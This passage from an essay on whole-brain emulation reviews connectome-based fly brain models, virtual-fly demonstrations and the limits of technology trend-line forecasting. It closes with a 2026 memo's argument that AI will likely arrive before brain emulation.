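The best evidence that wiring can be enough to emulate at least some behaviours comes from the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes an untrained simulation of 127,400 neurons built from the map of the female fly's brain.

They used a "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, one of the simplest descriptions of a spiking neuron. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts (mV). An incoming spike pushes the voltage up or down, depending on whether the synapse excites or inhibits, and the voltage then leaks back towards rest. If it reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires and resets. In symbols:

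- d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*_rest)) / *T*, where *v* is the voltage, *g* is the recent input and *T* is 20 milliseconds
- d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*, where *τ* is 5 milliseconds, so each input fades quickly
- each incoming spike changes *g* by 0.275 mV × the number of synapses, with a minus sign if they inhibit

The team tuned only the 0.275 mV parameter. They took the others from earlier work on flies and used the same values for every neuron. With these settings, a single synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.043 mV, so a resting neuron needs roughly 160 excitatory synapses acting at once to fire.

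The main test was feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired. It did, and more strongly on the opposite side, which fits the way real flies bend the proboscis towards food. They then compared the model with experiments on living flies:

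| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Known sugar-responsive cell types respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Switching on one of these types activates the motor neuron | 8 of 10 |
| Silencing a type known to be needed for feeding weakens the response | 3 of 5 |
| Screen of 106 types: switching this one on extends the proboscis | 10 of 11 |
| Screen of 106 types: switching this one on does nothing | 91 of 95 |
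| Silencing this type reduces the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| Silencing this type does not reduce the response to water | 4 of 5 |

They tested 164 predictions, and 91% were correct. That figure overstates the model's skill, because most cell types in the screen have no effect on the proboscis. Always predicting "no effect" would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, or 87%. Outside the screen, the model was right 84% of the time. But the screen also provides some of the best evidence for the model, which identified 10 of the 14 types that extended the proboscis, with only one false positive.

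The exact wiring mattered. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated the motor neuron in only one of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 when the strengths were correct.

The model also made unexpected predictions that proved correct. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding except when the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both the suppression and the exception. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, the model correctly predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons would barely activate a cell despite having 78 synapses onto it.

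The model's failures were mostly of the kind the worm experiment would suggest. One cell type it got wrong, Usnea, appears to depend on neuropeptides. Another, Phantom, seems to work by inhibiting a cell that inhibits others. The model can't reproduce this, because its neurons are silent until something activates them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect.

The worm and fly results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of worm neurons, whereas Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about short, well-studied routes from a sense to a movement in the fly. Shiu and colleagues warned that their model's absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate, and that it would do badly on circuits with a lot of signalling outside synapses.

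### Adding a task to the wiring

Modellers can also work out the missing numbers from the circuit's function. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They fixed about 1.5 million connections from the map and assumed neurons of the same type behave identically. This left 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type responds and how strongly each type acts on another.

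They then trained the network to detect motion in video clips, using standard deep learning methods. They gave it no recordings of real neurons. Because different settings might detect motion equally well, they trained 50 copies and examined the ten best.

Together, the ten models correctly predicted whether cells prefer light or dark for all 32 cell types whose preference was already known from experiments. They also identified the two families of cells known to detect the direction of motion. Models with the right wiring but random settings still predicted light and dark preferences well, but they predicted direction poorly. Models trained on the task with only coarse information about which cell types connect also did poorly. The method therefore needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task.

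This is strong evidence for one circuit, but vision is a favourable case. The fly's visual system repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, which is why 734 numbers were enough. Biologists also already knew what the system was for, whereas it is much less clear what task a modeller should choose for a whole brain. Lappalainen and colleagues found that their approach is more likely to work when each neuron connects to relatively few others, though this is common in real brains.

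Others have begun using the map to propose functions that nobody has measured. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from the wiring that six cell types help flies see shapes, which experimenters can now test. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, he called models like these the beginning of "an entirely new field".

### How much activity modellers need to record

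Theorists have studied the same problem in artificial networks, where they know the right answer. In Beiran's *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a "teacher" network represents the brain and a "student" network learns to copy it. Both have the same wiring, but the student starts with different values for the properties of its neurons and synapses. Beiran found that the shared wiring often allowed the student to behave quite differently from the teacher, even when both performed the same task. Recording a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove this ambiguity, and the theory can help identify which ones to record.

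If that is true of brains, the case for emulation is much stronger. Recording every neuron in a mouse looks infeasible, but recording a well-chosen few per cent might be feasible. However, the student has the teacher's complete wiring, while a worm modeller with only the synapses does not, because some signals travel outside synapses. Randi and colleagues' fit remained poor even though they had measured most pairs of neurons in the head.

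Without a wiring map, modellers seem to need far more data. Arani (2019), in *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings*, used recordings of only some units to try to reconstruct a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. This worked if enough units were recorded, though they could be considerably fewer than the whole network contained. Many recordings of small random groups also worked surprisingly well. Arani concluded that researchers would have to record many more neurons than they do now to do the same for real brains.

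Zanichelli and colleagues argue that passive recordings are often not enough to set a model's parameters, because when two neurons become active together, one may be driving the other or a third may be driving both. They say researchers need to stimulate neurons and measure what changes, and they call a complete map of the causal influences between neurons an effectome.

*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* offers some hope that measuring how neurons affect one another could be manageable. In its model of the fly brain, activity breaks down into small, largely independent circuits, and stimulating one has little effect on neurons outside it. If living flies are similar, experimenters could measure one circuit at a time. Nobody has yet done enough stimulation experiments to know whether they are.

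### Virtual flies

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae and then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had connected a complete brain emulation to a simulated body. The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes the fly as an integration of parts that others had already published:

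| Part | Source |
|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu and colleagues' wiring model |
| Vision | Lappalainen and colleagues' model, with little effect on behaviour so far |
| Taste and touch | Eon's team chose which sensory neurons to activate for virtual food and dust |
| Brain-to-body link | A few neurons, with effects on speed, turning, grooming and feeding that the team set by hand |
| Leg movements | Existing controllers, trained to imitate real flies |
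| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's model reads only a handful of them. The simulated brain influences when the fly turns, grooms or eats, while the trained controllers determine how the legs move. The company compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. It also says the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole behaviour.

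Realistic walking by a virtual fly is poor evidence that the brain model controlling it is accurate. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington showed this by attaching a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body, as reported in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Her team trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked well even though worms have no legs.

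Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual-system model, told The Transmitter that if a random network were connected to the fly body the way Eon connected its model, it might also produce a walking fly. The obvious control is to scramble the wiring and see whether the behaviour persists. Shiu and colleagues had done this for feeding in their original model, but Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to judge the embodied version. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 emulation report, agreed that the embodied version was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

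Hobbyists went further in September 2026, after the release of the male fly map, which includes the nerve cord. Alex Wormuth connected a simulation of it to the video game Doom. According to HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, each frame of the game stimulated the fly's sensory neurons, and the resulting activity controlled the player. Taking damage activated two dopamine neurons, which was meant to help the fly learn. A fly can learn from such a signal only if its synapses can change, and a wiring map doesn't show the rules for those changes. Another programmer, Jessica Paquette, had the fly brain play Super Mario 64. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) reported that Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls in her video.

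In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked at the code behind these demonstrations where he could find it, and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said that it was overtrained on a single track and did not work on others, so it was hardly using what it "saw". Mineault wrote that "the connectome is beside the point" in other demonstrations, where developers had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or changed its connection strengths through training.

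Mineault still considers the wiring an important constraint, especially in flies, whose brains are very similar from one individual to the next. Learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex than of the fly brain, so even if fly models succeed mainly because of the wiring, the same approach may work less well in a mouse or a human.

### Markram's ten years

The best-known forecast of a simulated human brain came from Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who directed the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. At a TED conference in July 2009, he said his team could build a human brain within ten years.

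Blue Brain had not produced a working simulation of a human brain by 2019. Its best-known result, published in 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a small piece of a young rat's cortex. A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons. The team modelled the neurons' electrical behaviour in great detail but had no complete map of the tissue, so it generated the connections from statistical rules. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to found, ran from 2013 to 2023 and did not produce a working human brain simulation either.

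Markram's forecast looks a little better if it required only a simulation with enough neurons. Researchers have since run simplified models approaching human scale, though only as feasibility tests. But Markram said his hologram would talk, so the forecast failed by his own standard. It would probably have failed even with faster computers, because nobody had the wiring data or the measurements to put into them.

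The Allen Institute says that scientists have models of certain regions of the mouse brain, including a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. That is about 0.3% of the brain.

### Data as the main barrier

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data limits brain models more fundamentally than computing does. Even with unlimited hardware, nobody could fill in the correct values for a model's parameters. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons would take about 0.1 petaflops (10¹⁴ calculations a second), which a single advanced graphics processor can already provide. Storing the model would take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, or four to seven of the processors they considered, which hold up to 288 gigabytes each. Passing signals between processors would slow the simulation, and more detailed neurons would need more computing power and memory.

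The most valuable data would include recordings, wiring and molecular labels from the same animal, because individuals differ. Such datasets are extremely rare. Janelia's draft zebrafish map, made from a larva filmed beforehand, is a step towards one. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting complete datasets for worms, larval zebrafish and flies to find out which biological details an emulation needs. In mammals, where researchers can't record every neuron, modellers would have to use those findings to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry.

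The report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more funding and staff could make a large difference. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, where one of the report's authors works, said that scientists estimated full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly could be possible between 2029 and 2034. It put human emulation a few decades away.

The estimate for small brains is more credible than Dalrymple's was in 2011, because researchers now have the fly's wiring, large-scale recordings and models that make correct predictions. It is still optimistic, because researchers have yet to emulate the worm, which has about a three-hundredth as many neurons as a larval zebrafish and was mapped decades ago. The forecast may also be hard to score. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard test for an emulation, and they want one that covers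 behaviour and responses to stimulation as well as ordinary brain activity. For now, companies can announce a complete fly emulation without meeting a shared standard, as Eon did in March 2026.

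## When a trend line supports a forecast

The argument from instrument trends has three premises: some measure has improved steadily, it will keep improving at the same rate, and passing a threshold will lead to whole-brain maps. The first two premises could apply to almost any technology. Economists have tested them on transistors, solar panels and beer, which have much longer records than most brain instruments.

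### Testing trends on the past

The standard test is a hindcast, in which a researcher fits a trend to data up to a chosen past year and compares the resulting forecast with what happened next. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made more than 6,000 such forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies. Each forecast used only six years of data and extended up to 20 years ahead.

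They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the log of the cost, *μ* is the drift, or average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. In a random walk, the gain from an unusually good year is permanent, whereas with an ordinary trend line the cost returns to the line the next year. The random-walk forecast therefore starts at the latest data point and continues at the average past rate. That rate depends only on the first and last points, because the yearly changes add up to the difference between them.

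This simple model predicted the size of the errors well, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for good years tending to follow good years. That supports the first two premises for technologies that are already improving. But they dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for showing no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They tested for improvement over each complete series, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict. They could therefore have left out technologies that improved for a while and then stalled, which would make trends look more reliable than they are.

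### How errors grow

For a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, the expected squared error in the log of the cost is:

*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the drift, which adds to the error every year. The two are equal when *τ* = *m*, so misjudged drift is the larger source of error when a forecast looks further ahead than the data go back. The fraction in the middle allows for uncertainty about *K* and is close to 1 for a long series.

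The table applies the formula to forecasts 15 years ahead. The "typical error" is the square root of the expected squared error, converted to a multiple of the cost. The last column is the log error divided by the drift, which is roughly how far off a predicted date would be.

| Series | Past yearly changes | Yearly fall in log cost | Noise, *K* | Typical error in cost | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
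| Transistors | 37 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 3-fold | 2 years |
| DNA sequencing | 12 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 200-fold | 6 years |
| Cost per neuron, hypothetical yearly data | 5 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 4-fold | 10 years |

The last row is a hypothetical case in which connectomics laboratories had published a comparable cost per neuron every year for six years, and the cost had halved every 5.3 years, the rate since 1986. The noise is a guess based on Farmer and Lafond's finding that *K* is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement. If good years tend to follow good years as strongly as in their data, the errors in the table grow by about 40%. Even with this hypothetical data, which is better than anyone has, a forecast of a $1 billion mouse map in 2040 would then be uncertain by about 14 years either way.

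The actual cost line has perhaps four points, and so only three changes between them, which makes *m* − 3 zero and the formula gives no finite answer. The line does cover 39 years, and in a random walk a long span gives a good estimate of the drift even if most of the years are missing, provided one process was at work throughout. But automatic tracing changed the rate, and four points are too few to estimate either the noise or the date of the change.

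Some long series also speed up, as the number of neurons recorded by electrodes did. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of reaching orbit, reports faster progress since about 2010. Farmer and Lafond's data include such changes in pace, so the forecast errors they measured already reflect them, but a forecaster with one short series cannot tell whether a change is coming.

Adding a bend to a trend line does not reliably improve its forecasts. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies. They dropped one with an extra variable because it fitted past data well but made large, inconsistent forecasting errors. The same caution applies to Mineault's accelerating model of electrode recordings.

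### Time or production

The main question for Nagy and colleagues was whether costs fall with time or with production. The time-based formula is a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage each year. The alternative is Wright's law, which an engineer proposed for aircraft in 1936. In Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

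cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

where *x* is cumulative production and *B* and *w* are constants. Wright's law forecast slightly better, but the two were hard to separate because production of almost every technology had itself grown exponentially. If cost falls at rate *μ* and production grows at rate *g*, both laws hold, with *w* = *μ*/*g*. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two usually erred in the same direction. A forecaster therefore gains little reassurance from finding that both give the same answer.

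Whether costs fall with time or with production matters more in connectomics, where production comes in bursts. The main worm and fly maps released by 2025 contain about 330,000 neurons in total, 1,100 times as many as the 1986 map, while the cost per neuron fell 165-fold. Under Wright's law, that means the cost falls 40% each time total production doubles. It would reach $14 per neuron, low enough for a $1 billion mouse map, once researchers had reconstructed about 5 million neurons, or 7% of the number in a mouse brain. This calculation is no more reliable than the line against time, since it uses the same two endpoints and treats fly and mouse neurons as the same product. But it implies a different strategy for funders, who can wait until 2040 and pay less if costs fall with time, but need someone to start mapping before the price will drop if costs fall with production.

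### Four conditions for relying on a line

These studies, together with the record of brain instruments, suggest four conditions for using a trend line to date a map:

1. There are enough comparable data points to measure both the rate and the noise.
2. The unit on the graph tracks the goal.
3. Whatever drives the improvement will continue even if nobody funds the project being forecast.
4. The quantity is the project's binding constraint.

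Record-setting points, such as those on Stevenson and Kording's line, often violate the first condition, because a record can rise without any improvement in the instruments. Suppose two-thirds of laboratories record between half and twice as many neurons as the typical laboratory, and the counts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The best of ten laboratories will record about three times the typical number, and the best of 100 nearly six times. If the field grows from ten laboratories to 100, the record almost doubles even though the typical number stays the same.

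A record also makes a bad starting point for a forecast, because it may owe something to luck or unusual effort. If the latest point is twice as high as the underlying trend, a random-walk forecast starts twice too high and also overestimates the rate. The forecast for 15 years ahead is then 16 times too high if the rate comes from five yearly changes, and less than three times too high if it comes from 37. The estimated rate also depends on the first point. Stevenson Lab's web page traces simultaneous recording back to work on a frog's nerve in 1929, but sensibly starts its list around 1950, when researchers began using several electrodes. A line starting in 1929 would have a different slope. Forecasters can reduce these problems by tracking a standard product, such as the best probe a laboratory can buy, instead of the best published result.

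According to Farmer and Lafond, finding a unit that keeps its meaning over time is a problem throughout technology forecasting. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is a good unit because it is the same amount of energy in any decade, while a television is a poor one because the quality of televisions has changed so much. Reconstructed neurons and recorded neurons are more like televisions, because what counts as one differs between projects.

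The third condition follows from Sandberg and Bostrom's question of who would pay for each technology. Computing has a mass market, but anyone who extrapolates progress in slicing whole brains assumes that someone will keep funding the work, which is close to assuming that the project will happen.

Growth can level off even when it has a strong driver. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of 120 mature technologies to study S-curves, in which growth starts slowly, accelerates and then levels off. It notes that past forecasts of such growth have been unreliable, though it covers how widely people use a technology, not how well the technology performs. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa argues that the usual problem with S-curves is how people interpret them, not the curves themselves.

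### The slowest step

The fourth condition tests the third premise, that a better instrument will lead to a whole map. Speeding up a quick step does little to shorten a project, because the project takes as long as its slowest step if the steps run at the same time, and as long as all of them combined if they run one after another.

Farmer and Lafond give an example from coal power. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and its price has not fallen over the long term. Even if power stations were free to build and run, the electricity would still cost about 40% as much as it does now. The cost of building power stations fell for much of the last century, but a forecast based only on that trend would have missed this limit.

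Imaging's share of a brain map's total cost limits the savings from cheaper imaging, and that share grows as proofreading gets cheaper. At Payne's lowest prices for a mouse map, cutting imaging costs by 90% saves only 3% of the total, because proofreading costs so much more. If proofreading falls to $250 million, the same cut saves 20% of the smaller total.

A trend line through the total cost can therefore mislead even when every figure is correct. Suppose proofreading starts at Payne's lower figure of $7 billion and halves every 16 months, as the time per neuron recently did, while the other steps stay at $1.1 billion. The total falls from $8.1 billion to about $2 billion in four years. Extending that line gives a forecast of $480 million after another four years, but the actual total would be $1.2 billion because the other steps would still cost $1.1 billion. Projecting each component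 separately would avoid this error.

Steps that cost little today, such as storage, could also come to limit progress. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recent compression methods shrink image data up to 128-fold. That would reduce the million terabytes expected from a mouse brain to about 8,000, four times the size of the MICrONS dataset. If compression that strong erased thin axons, storage could become a major expense.

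When a goal depends on several steps, uncertainty about when each will be ready makes the goal likely to be reached later than the individual dates suggest. Suppose three independent steps each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2040. The chance that all three are ready by then is 12.5%. If each date has a standard deviation of ten years, the chance that all three are ready reaches 50% in about 2048. Sandberg's 2014 model includes this effect. The delay is smaller if the steps tend to succeed together, for example because the same funding or the same advances in AI speed up all of them.

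Applied to the four main trends in brain instruments, the conditions give these results:

| Trend | Enough comparable points? | Unit tracks the goal? | Independent driver? | Binding constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Many, but from different kinds of scan | No, sharper images don't cover more tissue | Mostly, from hospitals and industry | Only in living brains |
| Imaging throughput | No, a few machines since 2008 | Yes, at a fixed resolution and counting stoppages | Partly, from chip-making | Not for recent maps; probably for a human brain |
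| Cost per neuron | No, three projects and some estimates | Partly, since neurons differ in size | Partly, from AI | Yes, where money sets the date |
| Neurons recorded | Yes for electrodes, but all are records | Poorly, since it omits timing and coverage | Partly, from chips and light sensors | For emulation, not for maps |

None of the four trends meets every condition. Cost per neuron comes closest to measuring what a funder needs to know, but it has the least data. The price of computing meets the first three conditions better than any of the four, which helps explain why forecasters liked it. It fails the fourth condition because the main shortage is now data about brains.

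### The case for trend lines

A trend line with several faults may still forecast better than someone's opinion, which is often the alternative. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both methods on six energy technologies. They used Moore's and Wright's laws to make forecasts from various past years, then compared these and experts' forecasts with the costs observed in 2019. The trend models' forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their stated ranges were more likely to include them. Despite this record, the experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the models did.

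Other evidence supports this. Farmer and Lafond report that, for decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* notes that most energy-economy models overestimated the cost of renewable energy. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reports that *MIT Technology Review*'s picks of breakthrough technologies also did poorly, and recommends watching how technologies become economically feasible. In brain recording, Stevenson and Kording's trend line came much closer than DARPA's target to what electrodes achieved.

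Trend lines are also useful when the answer only has to be roughly right. Sandberg wrote that comparing requirements with current trends can give an "order of magnitude estimate" of how close a technology is. If an instrument falls short by a factor of a million and its performance doubles every seven years, closing the gap will take more than a century, and even a large error in the rate will not move the date to next year. Anyone who claims the instrument will be ready in five years then needs to explain specifically what will break the trend.

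This case is strongest for products that companies make in large numbers, because most of the test data came from them. Nobody has tested trend lines on a large set of one-off scientific achievements. The direction of the error is also unclear. Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, but Meng and colleagues found that all the methods they tested underestimated progress in almost every technology. Forecasters therefore can't correct for bias by adding or subtracting a few years.

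### What a funded project would need

A forecaster can instead estimate the work itself, by adding up the tissue to be cut, the voxels to be imaged and the neurons to be corrected, then dividing each by the rate that one machine or person can achieve. This shows how many machines and people would be needed to finish in a chosen time, and what they would cost. Merkle arrived at his figure of a thousand microscopes this way in 1989, and Wellcome's report used the same method for the mouse.

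A project-based estimate does not need a long history, so it suits a field with only a handful of maps. It lists the cost and duration of every step, which shows which step limits the project. It also separates how long the work takes from when someone agrees to fund it. Sandberg's model puts no limit on the scanning budget, though he suggested adding one, so its forecasts don't show whether a technically possible project would be affordable.

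The budget may depend as much on institutions as on instruments. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that ordinary academic laboratories are poorly suited to building whole pipelines alone. They recommend start-ups and focused research organisations, which are non-profit teams set up to produce a particular tool or dataset. Early worm projects such as Nemaload, which lacked the combination of tools they needed, helped inspire this model.

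Project-based estimates tend to leave things out, as Plaza's did for the fly, and they depend on working speeds that nobody has yet measured at scale. A 10 mm³ pilot would be a better guide to how many microscopes a mouse brain needs than another decade of data on peak speeds.

Trends also work well within project estimates, which can use a trend for each component that has a good one, such as computing, and a measured rate for everything else. Where a component is too new to have a trend, forecasters can ask experts about its characteristics instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a component is and how much customising it needs, and forecasters then look up how fast the costs of similar technologies have fallen. In tests on solar and wind power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges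 overlapped with actual costs. Applied to connectomics, the method would probably predict faster progress for mass-produced sensors than for a machine that cuts a whole brain without losing a section.

Neither approach can predict when a step will be finished if nobody yet knows how to do it. For example, a project manager can calculate how many microscopes are needed to image a mouse brain, but not how many experiments it will take to learn how the brain's synapses change with learning.

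## Emulation forecasts and the arrival of AI

Better brain instruments can lead to AI only if emulation arrives before people build AI some other way. Forecasters once had good reasons to think emulation might come first.

### Why emulation looked easier to forecast

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom contrasted emulation, which had a well-defined goal, with AI, which lacked a "clear metric of how far we are from success". A forecaster could estimate how many voxels, neurons and calculations emulating a human brain would involve, then compare these with what machines of the time could handle. Nobody could do the same for AI because the missing ideas were unknown.

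Bostrom made a similar case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a chapter summary, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, he expected incremental progress to deliver the necessary scanning, modelling and computing very roughly by mid-century. This would require no theoretical breakthrough, since engineers would be copying a design that already worked.

AI researchers disagreed about whether emulation mattered. Bostrom and Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. Among people surveyed at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area), 46% chose emulation, but none of the respondents from the 100 most-cited AI authors did.

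The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), expected emulations to become cheap "within perhaps a century" and then displace people from most jobs. In a passage excerpted in *brain emulation*, he compared emulation to moving a program to a new computer. A programmer can do this by making the new machine imitate the old one's basic instructions, without understanding the program.

Hanson's case depended as much on AI progressing slowly as on brain emulation arriving soon. According to Diplomatic Courier's review of the book, he estimated that full AI would take two to four centuries at the usual rate of progress in software. His date for emulation could still turn out to be right, but AI has progressed far faster than he estimated.

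He also defended long-range forecasting in general. *Book Review* (2016) quotes his argument that the future costs of batteries and solar cells can be predicted reliably because they fall with cumulative production. He cited the tests by Nagy and colleagues. Emulation needs both computers and brain maps, but computers resemble those products much more than brain maps do, and cheaper computers also help AI.

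Bostrom and Hanson both thought it mattered which technology matured last. Bostrom thought the order determined how much warning people would get. In the main version of Sandberg's 2014 model, computing was most often the last to mature, but it now looks likely to be ready before the other technologies. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, according to Schons. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120 of real speed. The researchers had no map of a human brain, so they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's head and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses.

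### AI came first

AI trained on large amounts of data has overtaken emulation by a wide margin. As of December 2026, professionals use it widely, and it does a growing share of AI research. The largest complete brain map is of a fly, and nobody has emulated even a worm.

AI still does worse than people at some kinds of work, so emulation could in principle be the first route to fully human-level AI. But researchers would have to get from a fly's wiring diagram to a working emulation of a human brain before AI developers closed the remaining gap.

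AI developers had no clear metric for how far they had left to go, but they could still improve their systems by training them with more data and computing power. The metrics for emulation were also less useful than they looked in 2008. Forecasters could measure how far they were from a complete scan, but they still don't know how much detail the scan must include, and the field has no standard test for a finished emulation.

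Forecasters might also have had trouble predicting emulation from its early results. One contributor to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* argued that emulation is an unusual candidate for a sudden jump in technology, because it would be "stealing" a design instead of developing one. A half-finished brain map couldn't do half of a person's work. AI systems, by contrast, were useful long before they matched people, and the money they earned helped pay for later systems.

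### The 2026 analysis

The most detailed recent comparison is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo that draws mainly on Zanichelli and colleagues' report. Its author describes the estimates as rough and used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help with them and to write the appendices.

The memo splits emulation into two problems, both of which must be solved. Scanning means reading out a particular brain, including which neurons connect and how strongly. "Functionalization" means finding the rules by which neurons compute and change over time.

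For scanning, the memo estimates how many microscopes would be needed to image a human brain in one year:

| Method | Microscopes needed for one year | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopes at current speeds | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Sixteenfold expansion with a standard light microscope | 900,000 | Not given |
| Sixteenfold expansion with faster light-sheet optics | 16,000 | $4 billion |

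The electron microscope figure starts from a calculation in the 2025 report that 20 machines would take about four years to scan a mouse brain. Nobody has done this, although the memo describes the scan as completed. The real number of machines needed could be several times higher.

The $4 billion figure is more interesting because it is affordable. It is also close to Collins and colleagues' estimate for light-sheet microscopes, which works out at $3.4 billion for a one-year scan. But both figures depend on a combination of techniques that nobody has yet made work for mapping.

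Preparing the tissue for a one-year scan would take 1,000 to 2,000 people. Counting the workers who build the microscopes, the project would employ 1,500 to 4,000 people at its peak, about as many as one large factory. A three-month scan would need four times as many people and machines. The chemical steps would still take several weeks, however much anyone spent.

The memo has to assume that software will do the proofreading. At the 3.5 hours per neuron that experts spent on the human cortex sample, proofreading a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

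Functionalization is harder for processes that unfold over longer periods. Biophysicists have good equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds. They know much less about how synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, or how connections appear and disappear over days. Most brain models leave these changes out. According to the memo, such a "frozen" emulation would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories.

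To find the missing rules, researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then destroy them to measure what changed. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the scan. Nobody knows how many measurements they would need, because nobody has worked out the full rules for even one type of neuron.

The memo relies on Schons for its dates. He puts the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at about $1 billion, and the first human one in the late 2040s, at tens of billions. Both estimates depend on first emulating a smaller brain. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so it gives emulation little chance of coming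 first.

If AGI arrived tomorrow, the memo expects the remaining work to go roughly like this:

| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Finding the rules by which neurons work | 3–12 |
| Scanning, emulating and checking at least one mouse | 2–4 |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 |
| Total, if done in sequence | 7–20 |

The memo's opening summary says instead that emulation could come "several years after AGI", and the memo doesn't explain the difference. The longer estimate may be more realistic, since the table allows for only a few failed attempts and no tests on monkeys.

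Even a successful emulation would be expensive to run. The memo's central estimate is that one human emulation would need the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia processors common in AI data centres, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. Renting them would cost about $40,000 an hour. The emulation might think up to five times as fast as a person, which would cut the cost to as little as $8,000 for each hour's worth of human thought. The memo's figure for a senior professional is $200 an hour.

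The memo concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with AI at intellectual work, and that funding them now is probably not a cost-effective way to make AI safer. It estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would bring emulation forward by about nine days, which would help only if the world had paused AI development and the pause then collapsed at almost exactly the wrong time.

This conclusion is only about the risks of AI. Schons also began studying emulation because he hoped it would make AI safer, but he is now less certain that it will. He thinks it may be more useful for testing ideas about the brain and mental illness on a computer before trying them in living animals.

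### How much AI could speed up the work

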